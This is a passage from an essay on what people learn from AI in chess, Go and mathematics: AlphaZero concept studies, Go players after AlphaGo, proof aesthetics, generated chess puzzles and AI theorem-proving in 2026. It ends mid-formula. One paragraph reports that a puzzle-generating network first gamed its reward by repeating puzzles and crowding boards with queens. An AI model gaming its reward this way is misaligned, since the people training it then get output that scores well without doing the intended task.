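Researchers found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Most were hard to detect until about 32,000 training steps, after which detection improved quickly. When the researchers estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's forecasts, the values settled close to the ones beginners learn. Kramnik, who had not yet seen these results, studied games between earlier and later versions. He judged that the program first learned what the pieces were worth, then how to keep a king safe, and then which attacks would succeed.

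AlphaZero's choice of first moves narrowed as it trained, whereas human players' choices widened over the centuries. Between 1400 and 1800, nearly all recorded games began with the king's pawn moving two squares. The variety of first moves in that period was equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely choices, and it had grown to about 3.7 by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves equally likely and narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven.

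McGrath and colleagues also trained the system four times from different random starting points and compared how the resulting networks played the Spanish Opening. Two of them gave about 90% probability to the Berlin Defence. The other two gave between 86% and 89% to a different move, which masters consider just as good. Someone copying one of these networks would have wrongly concluded that its preferred move was better, when the preference came from chance in training.

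Finding a concept in the network's numbers doesn't prove that the program uses it to choose moves. The method also finds only concepts that researchers think to look for, so it can't reveal any that people don't yet know.

### Four grandmasters and a queen sacrifice

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already know. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, meaning a set of weights that gives any position a score, and searched for useful directions in several stages.

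"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" starts with positions from AlphaZero's games on which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had presumably learned something late in its training that mattered in these positions. For each position, the method compares the line that the search chose with some inferior lines that it rejected, and looks for the simplest weights on the network's internal numbers that score the chosen line higher at every step. Real networks have thousands of these numbers, but suppose one had only three, and they were (5, 2, 1) along the good line and (3, 2, 4) along the bad one. The weights (1, 0, 0) would score the lines 5 and 3, separating them with just one of the numbers.

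Most directions found this way are useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they checked whether each concept could be taught to a machine. They collected other positions in which the same weights separated good play from bad, and took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of them. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. Then they dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these were no easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

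The last stage involved people. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the four grandmasters were Kramnik, Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, and chose a move in each. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, because the researchers had no words for them. Schut and colleagues published the scores without names:

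| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined share of correct answers, meaning moves that matched AlphaZero's, rose from 25% to 47%. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. If each rise or fall were a coin toss, at least eight of the ten would be rises about one time in 18.

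The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could shift that average) of 0.12. That error looks too small. Changes of whole puzzles in the pattern just described would give a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the gain less than three times its error, not seven times. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. The second set may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. They also mention that the lesson may only have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves.

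One of the puzzles shows how hard it is to say what anybody learned. The grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black could drive it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreated to e3. It used an extra move to get the pawn to h6. Four moves later, White can give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. White is better if the pawn is on h6 but losing if it is still on h7.

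The Lichess post argues that grandmasters already know how to provoke a weakness of this kind. They may have missed the move because they didn't calculate as far as the queen sacrifice, in which case there was no new concept to learn. Schut and colleagues had already partly answered this by arguing that the novelty lies in how familiar ideas combine. One grandmaster called an idea in another puzzle for the same concept useful but "not natural". The experiment can't show which view is right, because a player who had learned to calculate unnatural moves a little further would also have scored better. Either way, the grandmasters learned something they could use in positions they hadn't seen, which copying alone wouldn't allow, though neither they nor the researchers could say exactly what it was.

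### Go players after AlphaGo

Go gives much more data. Two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, and until 2016 the best professionals were far stronger than any program. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the very best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 games. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer it. According to Dean, Lee said afterwards that he had thought the program only calculated probabilities, but that this move had changed his mind and "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

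AlphaGo had studied human games, but its successors learned only from self-play, and in 2017 a free program of comparable strength was released to the public. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) used that release to measure learning in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They examined 749,190 moves by 1,241 Go professionals in 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, and calculated how far each move left the player's chance of winning below what the program's best move would have given. The average shortfall was 2.47 percentage points a move before the release. It then shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%, and by about half when the improvement was greatest. Professionals can't consult a program during a game, so the change reflects what they had learned beforehand.

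Players made fewer big errors, and the worst error in a game became smaller. Younger professionals gained more than older ones, and the weaker players gained most. The improvement was largest early in the game.

Chess players showed no such jump when neural-network engines arrived. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that they had less left to learn. Chess players already had engines rated about 200 points above the best humans, and the new ones were only slightly better to learn from. The best earlier Go program was rated about 2000, against nearly 4000 for the top professional, so Go players had no program strong enough to learn from until the new ones passed 5000.

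Other things also changed in Go after 2016, so Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a natural comparison group. According to Bilalić and colleagues' summary of the study, professionals doing military service in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their colleagues did. In a second study, published in 2023, Shin's group found that players' decisions became both better and more novel after the programs arrived, and that the two changes were associated. Novel decisions were those that departed from sequences in earlier games.

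### Lee Sedol retires

Lee retired in 2019, at 36. In an interview with a Korean newspaper, reported by 연 (2026) in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, he called himself, with a laugh, the first person to lose his job to AI. He explained that he had learned Go as an art, and that art has no right answers and shouldn't have any. Once the programs came, he said, players were in effect studying from an answer sheet. He had hoped to advance the technique of the game, show others a way forward and inspire them, but he could not see how to do that when his own task was to understand the machine and follow it. Being a professional lost its meaning for him.

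Lee is a much clearer case than Carlsen of a great player giving up because of machines, since Carlsen kept playing. His case counts against any simple claim that machines leave the value of a game unchanged. But Lee does not say that understanding Go became worthless or that people stopped acquiring it. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that at a conference in September 2026 he compared the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo, now the top-ranked player, to that between heaven and earth. He also said Go had shown that people's ability rises quickly as they come to understand AI and learn from it.

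Lee had lost the chance to be the person who discovered things. John Danaher's argument predicts this loss for people who care about finding what nobody knew, rather than about enjoying the struggle. Few players could ever have suffered it, because most had always learned from somebody stronger. Shin Jinseo, who is 26, developed as a professional alongside the programs and seems to treat them as something to catch up with. In July 2026 he won a series against KataGo, one of the strongest programs, as PC Gamer reported in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. He said he had not beaten AI but was sure he had narrowed the gap (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*).

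### Copied or understood

Some of the improvement in Go must come from memorization. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how professionals' moves had drifted over 300 years towards those a self-taught program would choose, and how agreement rose steeply from 2017. It raises the possibility that people copy the program's solutions and pass them on. Choi and colleagues' study also suggests memorization. It covers 749,190 moves, exactly 30 per game, though professional games often last more than 200. These are probably the opening moves, which are the easiest to learn by heart.

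Shin and colleagues think people do more than copy the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* summarises their view that the programs improve human reasoning and encourage people to innovate. The increase in novelty supports this view, since a player who only copies soon gets lost in a position that nobody has prepared. The drop in large errors also supports it, if some of those errors came late in the game.

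A commenter on the essayist Henrik Karlsson's website suggests that both sides may be right. Players can ask a program what happens after the move they wanted to play, and see it refuted. Seeing many such refutations could train them to recognise patterns without giving them reasons they could state. The commenter also thinks Karlsson misread a graph when he wrote that the weakest professionals now play better than the strongest did before AI. If so, his claim overstates how much players learned.

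If understanding an idea means being able to explain it and use it in new cases, the h-pawn is the best example of machine knowledge that people came to understand. Club players can learn why the pawn belongs on h6, and masters have worked out the exceptions. Much of the rest seems to lie between understanding and copying. Go professionals and the four grandmasters chose better moves without being able to fully explain why, much as a skilled player often can't explain a good move found in seconds. People never learned a large part of what the machines had found. After their lessons from AlphaZero, the four grandmasters, who were among the best players in the world, still missed more than half of the puzzles.

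## Beauty in chess and mathematics when machines can produce it

People can enjoy a move or a proof that they could never have found, so machines might not diminish the beauty of chess and mathematics, and might even add to it. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, Hardy (1940) defended a life spent on mathematics much as one might defend a life spent on painting or poetry. He wrote that a mathematician makes patterns out of ideas, and that the patterns must be beautiful. He believed that most people can feel this beauty, partly because anyone who calls a chess problem beautiful is applauding mathematical beauty, though of a humble kind. He called chess problems "the hymn-tunes of mathematics".

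Hardy also thought chess problems trivial because they lack what he called seriousness. A serious theorem connects ideas that are linked to many others. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes matters throughout arithmetic, but people outside chess would think just as they do now if nobody had invented the game. A serious theorem need not be useful, and Hardy saw no practical use for Euclid's. He considered some mathematical facts trivial too, and suited to puzzle columns. For example, apart from palindromes, the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals are 8712, which is 4 × 2178, and 9801, which is 9 × 1089.

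Besides seriousness, Hardy named three qualities that make a proof beautiful: unexpectedness, inevitability and economy. The argument takes a surprising form, its conclusion must follow, and simple tools produce a far-reaching result.

### A proof and an endgame

If you draw some points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, must some line pass through exactly two of them? J. J. Sylvester asked this in 1893, and about fifty years passed before anyone proved that the answer is yes. *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) reprints a short proof by L. M. Kelly, which goes as follows.

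Take every line that passes through at least two of the points, and measure its distance from each point not on it. There are finitely many of these distances, so one is the smallest. Let L be the line and P the point that give this smallest distance. Then L passes through exactly two of the points.

Suppose L passed through three or more of the points. Let Q be the spot on L nearest to P. At least two of the points on L lie on the same side of Q, counting a point at Q as on either side. Call the nearer one A and the farther one B, and draw the line through P and B. The triangle PQB has a right angle at Q, so Q is closer to PB than it is to P. A is either at Q or between Q and B, so it is at least as close to PB as Q is. A is therefore closer to PB than P is to L, which contradicts the choice of P and L as the closest pair.

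Sylvester's question doesn't mention distance, so measuring distances is unexpected. Choosing the smallest distance makes the conclusion inevitable, and there are no separate cases to check. The proof also shows why the number of points must be finite. An infinite square grid has no smallest positive distance from a point to a line through two others, and every line through two of its points passes through infinitely many of them.

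Hardy was writing about chess problems, in which White has to force mate in a stated number of moves. In an endgame study, White only has to win or draw. In the most famous study, White has a king on b6 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d5. White moves first and wins.

The pawn goes to c7 and the rook checks from d6. The white king walks down the board to b5, b4 and b3, and the rook follows with checks from d5, d4 and d3. (If the king began by going to c5, the rook would drop to d1, ready to win a new queen with a check from c1.) Now the king steps to c2, which keeps the rook away from c1, and the pawn is sure to promote. Black's last trick is to play the rook to d4. If White makes a queen, Black gives up the rook on c4 with check, the queen has to take it, and Black has no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate.

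White promotes to a rook instead. The same sacrifice now fails, because a rook on c4 would leave the black king free to go to a2. White threatens mate on a8, and Black can stop it only by moving the rook to a4. The white king then goes to b3, attacking that rook, and White also threatens mate on c1. Black can't deal with both. Georges Barbier published the position in a Glasgow newspaper in 1895 as a draw, and Fernando Saavedra, a priest living in the city, pointed out that promoting to a rook wins.

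Choosing the weaker piece is about as unexpected as a chess move can be, and the study uses only four pieces. Hardy complained that a chess problem needs many variations, each with its own answer, whereas mathematicians find checking case after case dull. His complaint hardly applies to this study, because almost everything happens in one line of play. He would still have called the study trivial, which it is by his definition.

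### How people rate proofs

Hardy was describing his own taste. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. They then calculated the correlation between the ratings for "beautiful" and those for each of the other adjectives, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated.

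| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| ingenious | 0.60 |
| striking | 0.59 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| efficient | 0.33 |
| definitive | 0.26 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| minimal | 0.12 |
| simple | 0.08 |

If "ingenious" and "striking" stand for unexpectedness, the first of Hardy's qualities is closely associated with beauty. Economy has a weaker association, whether measured by "efficient", "minimal" or "simple", and so does inevitability, for which "definitive" is probably the nearest word. These matches are loose, since someone might call a proof economical without calling it simple. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that mathematicians asked to name a beautiful proof tend to think of a simple one because simple proofs are easier to remember.

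Those ratings show how each mathematician uses the words, but not whether mathematicians agree about a given proof. Inglis and Aberdein showed 112 mathematicians Kelly's proof from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of supposedly perfect proofs. The book's editors call Kelly's proof "simply the best", but the mathematicians disagreed widely. One group of 51 gave it high marks for its aesthetic qualities, precision and usefulness, 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and 36 gave it low marks for everything. The aesthetic score came from the words "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking", so a person who thought the proof lovely but slight would have scored it low. Even so, the result makes Hardy's confidence look misplaced. He could hardly believe that anyone who understood his two favourite proofs would deny their beauty.

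Mathematicians' aesthetic judgements also depend partly on what others think of a proof. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein found that pure mathematicians rated a proof higher on the aesthetic scale if they had learned that it came from *Proofs from the Book*.

People may agree more about a proof's character than about its merit. *The Universal Aesthetics of Mathematics* (Johnson and Steinerberger, 2017) found signs that people with varying amounts of mathematical experience make similar choices when asked to match mathematical arguments with paintings and pieces of music. Two people can agree that a proof feels more like Schubert than Bach and still disagree about whether it is good.

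### Composing with machines

A composer of endgame studies has to make sure that the intended solution works and that no other does. Solvers used to hunt for flaws by hand, and computers have since refuted many older studies. Thompson's table for two bishops against a knight ruined any study that relied on the old belief that this ending was a draw. Saavedra's win is sound, and a table for its four pieces confirms that promoting to a queen only draws.

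People still compose chess studies. Composers have used computers for years to check that their studies are sound, according to the grandmaster Jonathan Levitt, quoted in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025). An endgame tablebase can confirm that only one move wins, but most positions with a single winning move are dull, so someone has to pick out the few that are not.

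Researchers have tried to automate that as well. Iqbal, Van Der Heijden and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating the aesthetics of endgame studies*, adapted a program that scored the beauty of three-move mates so that it could score studies. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a neural network on about four million Lichess puzzles to write new positions one character at a time. They then trained it further with a reward for positions that had exactly one good move, provided the move was hard to see. They measured how hard a move was to see mainly by how deep Stockfish had to search before it settled on the move, which is a rough measure of unexpectedness.

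At first the network scored well by producing the same puzzle again and again or crowding the board with extra queens, and Feng and colleagues had to add rules against both. With these rules, the share of its positions that met the two conditions rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% among Lichess's own puzzles.

Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources in random order, on a scale from 0 to 3. These are the averages:

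| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Generated, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

The top row's lead over the books for creativity is much smaller than the spread of the ratings, but its lead for fun is more substantial. Experienced players picked the puzzles in that row, keeping only a few of the program's 50 highest-scoring positions in each theme. Puzzles that the program selected without their help rated below the books for both creativity and fun. The books were also at some disadvantage because Feng and colleagues used only positions that passed their engine checks.

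Veeriah and colleagues sent the hand-picked collection to three experts: Levitt, Matthew Sadler and Amatzia Avni, an international master of chess composition. The experts rarely chose the same favourites, but all three admired one puzzle. White, whose queen seems stranded on a7, puts one rook where a pawn can take it and leaves the other rook where the king can take it. White then moves the queen back to a1 instead of giving check. Once Black has taken both rooks, the queen moves along the long diagonal to f6, and Black can't stop the attack. From a1 the queen also guards the square from which Black wanted to give check.

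The experts also found some of the puzzles trivial or unnatural-looking, and said the collection lacked the depth of traditional studies. Levitt thought the endgames were not yet good enough to win prizes. Sadler loses interest when one side's pieces are obviously misplaced, because he wants to believe that two sensible players could have reached the position.

### Does beauty signal understanding?

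By November 2026 mathematicians were asking a similar question about proofs. In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, the algebraist Srivastava (2026) calls mathematics a search for truth that people understand and for beauty that signals their understanding. His example is an algebra that William Leavitt constructed in 1962. In ordinary linear algebra a line and a plane can't have the same structure, because their dimensions differ. Over Leavitt's algebra, one copy of the algebra has the same structure as n copies, for any chosen n of two or more. This was a curiosity for about forty years. Then mathematicians found a way to build an algebra from any network of dots and arrows, which let them read hard algebraic properties off a picture. Leavitt's algebra turned out to be the one for a single dot with n loops. Srivastava says that mathematicians needed all of this later work to understand Leavitt's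 theorem, though the theorem could be certified without it.

He concludes that if machines produce far more theorems than anyone can read, mathematicians can use their sense of beauty to choose which ones deserve attention.

The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota held that when his colleagues call a proof beautiful they mean that it is enlightening, and that they avoid the word "enlightening" because enlightenment comes in degrees. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis tested the link between beauty and understanding with 146 second-year students, who read Georg Cantor's proof that nobody can list all the numbers between 0 and 1. Given any such list, one can write down a number that differs from the first entry in its first decimal place, from the second entry in its second place, and so on, so it can't be on the list.

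The students rated the proof's aesthetic qualities and said how well they had understood it. They then took a 12-question test and wrote a short summary, which doctoral students judged. The aesthetic ratings correlated at 0.24 with how well students said they understood the proof, but at only 0.06 with their test scores and −0.02 with the quality of their summaries. The correlation with scores on the six questions that asked students to apply the proof's ideas to other cases or examples was 0.13, which could easily be due to chance. Students with better test scores rated the proof as more precise, so the test was measuring something.

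These results suggest that a sense of beauty goes with the feeling of having understood, which people can have without understanding. The study used one proof and students new to the subject, whereas Srivastava is thinking of people who have spent years in a field. Experts may be better at telling when they have understood. The link between "beautiful" and "enlightening" among the 255 mathematicians doesn't prove this, though, because they too were reporting their own impressions.

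Beauty and explanation can also occur separately in individual proofs. For example, no square number ends in 2, 3, 7 or 8. The last digit of a square depends only on the last digit of the number squared, so it is enough to check the digits 0 to 9, whose squares end in 0, 1, 4, 9, 6, 5, 6, 9, 4 and 1. Few people would call this proof beautiful, since it relies on the case-by-case checking that Hardy found dull, but it leaves nothing unexplained.

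Every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is 3² + 2². Hardy ranked this theorem among the finest in arithmetic but regretted that only a fairly expert mathematician could follow any proof of it. In 1990 Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof. It considers the ways to write the prime as x² + 4yz, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. For 13 there are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z pairs the first two and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged. If the number of triples is always odd, the swap must always leave at least one unchanged. That triple has y equal to z, so the prime is x² + (2y)².

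Zagier shows that the number of triples is odd by pairing them in a second way, which always leaves out exactly one. For 13, the second pairing joins (1, 3, 1) to (3, 1, 1) and leaves out (1, 1, 3). The pairing rule has three parts, which a patient reader can check with school algebra without seeing how anyone thought of them. Mathematicians later explained the rule with a picture of a square surrounded by four rectangles, like the sails of a windmill, but the proof was just as short and surprising before they had the picture.

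Zagier's proof could be called elegant rather than beautiful. *Reflecting on beauty* (2024) makes this distinction, using "elegant" for the way a proof works and "beautiful" for proofs that reveal why the theorem holds. But under this definition, people have to know that a proof explains the theorem before they can call it beautiful, so beauty can't help them choose which of a machine's proofs to read. Without that definition, beauty is a useful but often misleading hint, and it may become less reliable if developers train machines to produce it. In chess, Feng and colleagues found that some positions scored well only because the defender could give pointless checks that took up the engine's search.

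### Authors and readers

Someone has to enjoy a machine's work for it to be beautiful, but it is less clear that beauty depends on a human author. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*, the number theorist Daniel Litt says that if a language model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and explain the proof to him, he "would still very happily learn it." The eight players who rated the chess puzzles found the hand-picked machine positions more fun than those from books.

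But people's opinions of a work change with what they know about it, as the mathematicians' did when they heard that a proof came from a famous collection. A simple experiment, which none of these studies included, would be to show everyone the same puzzles or proofs and tell only half the participants that a machine was the author.

Whether people find beauty in machine-made chess may depend on whether it is a game or a composition. Hardy thought a great game of chess was mainly a psychological conflict between two trained minds, so he would have understood Häggström's lack of enthusiasm for games between engines. A chess study or a proof involves no such conflict. *Computational Aesthetics and Chess as an Art Form* (Iqbal and Yaacole, 2020) reports one philosopher's view that chess is not an art, because players don't intend it as one. A generated puzzle might then please people as a sunset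 does, even though nobody made it for them.

Hardy opens *A Mathematician's Apology* by saying that it is melancholy for a mathematician to write about mathematics instead of doing it, and adds that "exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds". He wanted to make the patterns himself, and would have seen a future in which people mostly admired a machine's patterns as a demotion. Chess composers can still do more than admire a machine's work. Levitt said of one generated endgame that a composer might add a move or two at the beginning and set up the position with a surprising sacrifice.

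## 2024 to 2026: AI overtakes mathematicians at proving theorems

Until 2024 no machine could prove theorems as well as a good mathematician. In July of that year Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaProof, together with a second program for geometry, had solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof learned by a method adapted from AlphaZero's and wrote its proofs in Lean.

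AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but most mathematicians doubted that this would carry over to research, according to Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*. In January 2026 Daniel Litt still put the best models at about the level of a contest problem. That judgement was obsolete by May, as Alberto (2026), who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, points out. These are some of the main results since then:

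| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture, from 1946 | An internal OpenAI model disproved it |
| 10 July | Cycle double cover conjecture, about 50 years old | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved it |
| 20 July | Jacobian conjecture, 87 years old | Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down |
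| 20 November | Navier–Stokes problem | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that they can break down with no outside force on the fluid |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, from 1859 | Alpöge proved it with Claude |
| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication, open since 1969 | OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4 |

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, remarks that the second Navier–Stokes result would have been huge news on any other day. The machines also found proofs quickly and cheaply. GPT-5.6 was prompted to work for at least eight hours on the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about loops in networks, and returned a proof after one. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results and put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 at its public prices.

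Pagel went through Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and found that mathematicians had solved about three famous ones a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. By the end of November, the 2026 count was 13, all with AI. People still chose the problems and often steered the AI. Akhil Mathew, for instance, prompted the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

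### One problem, two solutions

One of the problems that AlphaProof solved in 2024 was to find all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. If a = 2 and b = 3, then for n = 5 the two numbers are 35 and 245, and their greatest common divisor is 35. For n = 6 they are 67 and 731, and their greatest common divisor is 1. The pair is not a solution if the greatest common divisor keeps changing however large n gets.

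In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the number theorist and Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh compares AlphaProof's solution with his own. Both solutions use modular arithmetic, which considers only remainders. For example, two numbers are equal modulo 7, written with ≡, if they leave the same remainder when divided by 7.

AlphaProof's solution works modulo ab + 1, which is 7 in the example. Since ab ≡ −1, multiplying a by −b gives 1, so −b acts as 1/a. The solution also uses Euler's theorem, which involves φ(ab + 1), the count of numbers up to ab + 1 that share no factor with it (6 in the example). Since a and b share no factor with ab + 1, the theorem implies that raising either to any multiple of φ(ab + 1) gives 1.

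If n is one less than a multiple of φ(ab + 1), then aⁿ × a ≡ 1 modulo ab + 1, so aⁿ ≡ −b and ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b. The same argument with a and b swapped shows that ab + 1 divides bⁿ + a. So ab + 1 divides their greatest common divisor for infinitely many n, and if that divisor is eventually constant, ab + 1 must divide it for every large n.

Next choose n to be a large multiple of φ(ab + 1). Then aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1 when divided by ab + 1, so ab + 1 has to divide both b + 1 and a + 1. A number can't divide a smaller positive number, so ab + 1 is at most b + 1, which forces a = 1. In the same way, b = 1. This pair works because aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a are then always 2, so it is the only solution. For a = 2 and b = 3, the greatest common divisor is a multiple of 7 when n is 5, 11 or 17 but not when n is 6, 12 or 18.

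Venkatesh used a standard method in number theory, working modulo one prime p at a time. If the divisor settles, then p divides it either for all large n or for none. Modulo a prime, every remainder except 0 is a power of one particular remainder, so remainders have logarithms, and one can approach aⁿ ≡ −b much as one would at school. He suspected from the algebra that primes dividing ab + 1 would cause trouble.

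He leaves out the details, which can go as follows. If a prime p divides ab + 1, then p divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a whenever n is one less than a multiple of p − 1. If their greatest common divisor is eventually constant, p must also divide both when n is a large multiple of p − 1, so p divides a + 1 and b + 1. Then a and b are both −1 modulo p, so ab + 1 ≡ 2 and p = 2. Hence ab + 1 is a power of 2. If it is 2, then a = b = 1. If it is 4 or more, one of a and b leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and the other leaves 3. Then 4 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a for odd n but only one of them for even n, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

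AlphaProof's solution is shorter because it treats all the primes that divide ab + 1 at once. Venkatesh doesn't know how the program arrived at ab + 1. It may have tried many moduli to see which simplified the problem, and he doubts that describing the search in terms of human thought would help. Human solutions to the problem also use ab + 1, but Venkatesh's own approach shows more clearly why mathematicians keep certain concepts.

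Arithmetic modulo a prime lets people reuse what they learned at school, including division and logarithms, across a vast range of problems, so they have less to remember. Much of this fails for other moduli. Modulo 6, for example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 are equal, but 1 and 4 are not, so the 2 can't be cancelled. A program with plenty of memory has no particular reason to prefer primes. Venkatesh concludes that arithmetic modulo a prime stands out partly because it suits human psychology. Its familiarity can also mislead people. In the first version of his argument, he divided modulo p − 1, where that wasn't allowed, and he noticed only when he wrote the essay.

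Which concepts are worth having also depends on what is easy to calculate. In the nineteenth century Heinrich Weber used an awkward family of functions where modern number theorists use a single function, j. For one standard input, the value of Weber's function solves x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0, while that of j solves an equation with a 15-digit coefficient. Weber calculated by hand, so the smaller numbers mattered to him, but a computer makes the difference trivial. In 1952 the schoolteacher Kurt Heegner used Weber's functions to solve a problem of Gauss's, and mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death. Venkatesh thinks this may have been partly because Weber's explicit style had gone out of fashion.

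He expects machines to change mathematical concepts again, because machines and concepts are rival ways to save people effort. He once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative, and he wouldn't have bothered if a machine could have told him. If machines make many concepts unnecessary, mathematicians a generation apart might barely understand each other. One olympiad problem is enough to show that a correct and even elegant proof can come without any account of how someone might have thought of it, but not to show how likely such a divide between generations is.

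### Generating, verifying, digesting

In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Terence Tao divided solving a problem into three stages: generating a proof, checking it for errors, and digesting it. People digest a proof by working out its main ideas, how it relates to earlier work, how one might have found it and what it makes possible. Until about 2025 all three stages were hard and people did nearly all the work. Someone who had spent months finding a proof usually understood it by the end, so nobody had to ask for digestion separately. AI has since made the first two stages much faster, but Tao said the third had "not budged", and he called the result "proof indigestion".

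Tao's test for a digested proof is whether somebody can give a talk about it and take questions. A proof that Lean has verified can still fail this test. He described an AI-written solution, about ten pages long, to a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. One of its main lemmas was Mertens's theorem, a standard result about primes from 1874. A human author would have cited the theorem, but the solution proved it from scratch without naming it, so a reader could mistake it for the main idea of the argument. Tao also said that the queue of AI solutions waiting for assessment on a website that tracks Erdős's problems had grown from one or two to about 20. Some people who submitted proofs included a note saying they had no time to check them.

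Some of the delay comes from mathematicians giving credit to the first person to prove a theorem and the first to formalise it. If an AI system turned a famous classification theorem into a million lines of tangled Lean code, people would learn that the theorem is true, which they already believed. Far fewer volunteers would then want to write a clear version, because the credit for being first would be gone. Thurston had seen people leave the study of foliations for a similar reason.

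There are also too few mathematicians to find illuminating proofs of many major theorems. In 1975 Endre Szemerédi proved that any reasonably dense set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Other mathematicians later found more illuminating proofs, which their colleagues celebrated even though the theorem was already known. Tao worried about what would happen if there were ten or a hundred theorems of that importance and too few mathematicians like Timothy Gowers, who found one of the later proofs, to work on them.

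Even an expert with plenty of time can't finish the job quickly, because people sometimes see what a proof is good for only years later, when it proves useful in another field. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao added two later stages, in which other mathematicians take up a result and somebody puts it in a textbook. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes him as saying that engineers and physicists won't dig through recent research papers, so the most valuable applications come only after the textbooks.

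### Three factors of one cubic

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take a point (x, y, z) to another point, using polynomials for the three new coordinates. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around each point, with a minus sign if the map also turns the region into its mirror image. If the determinant is the same number everywhere and that number is not zero, the map never sends two nearby points to the same place. The conjecture held that it then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. The counterexample is short enough to print:

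F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

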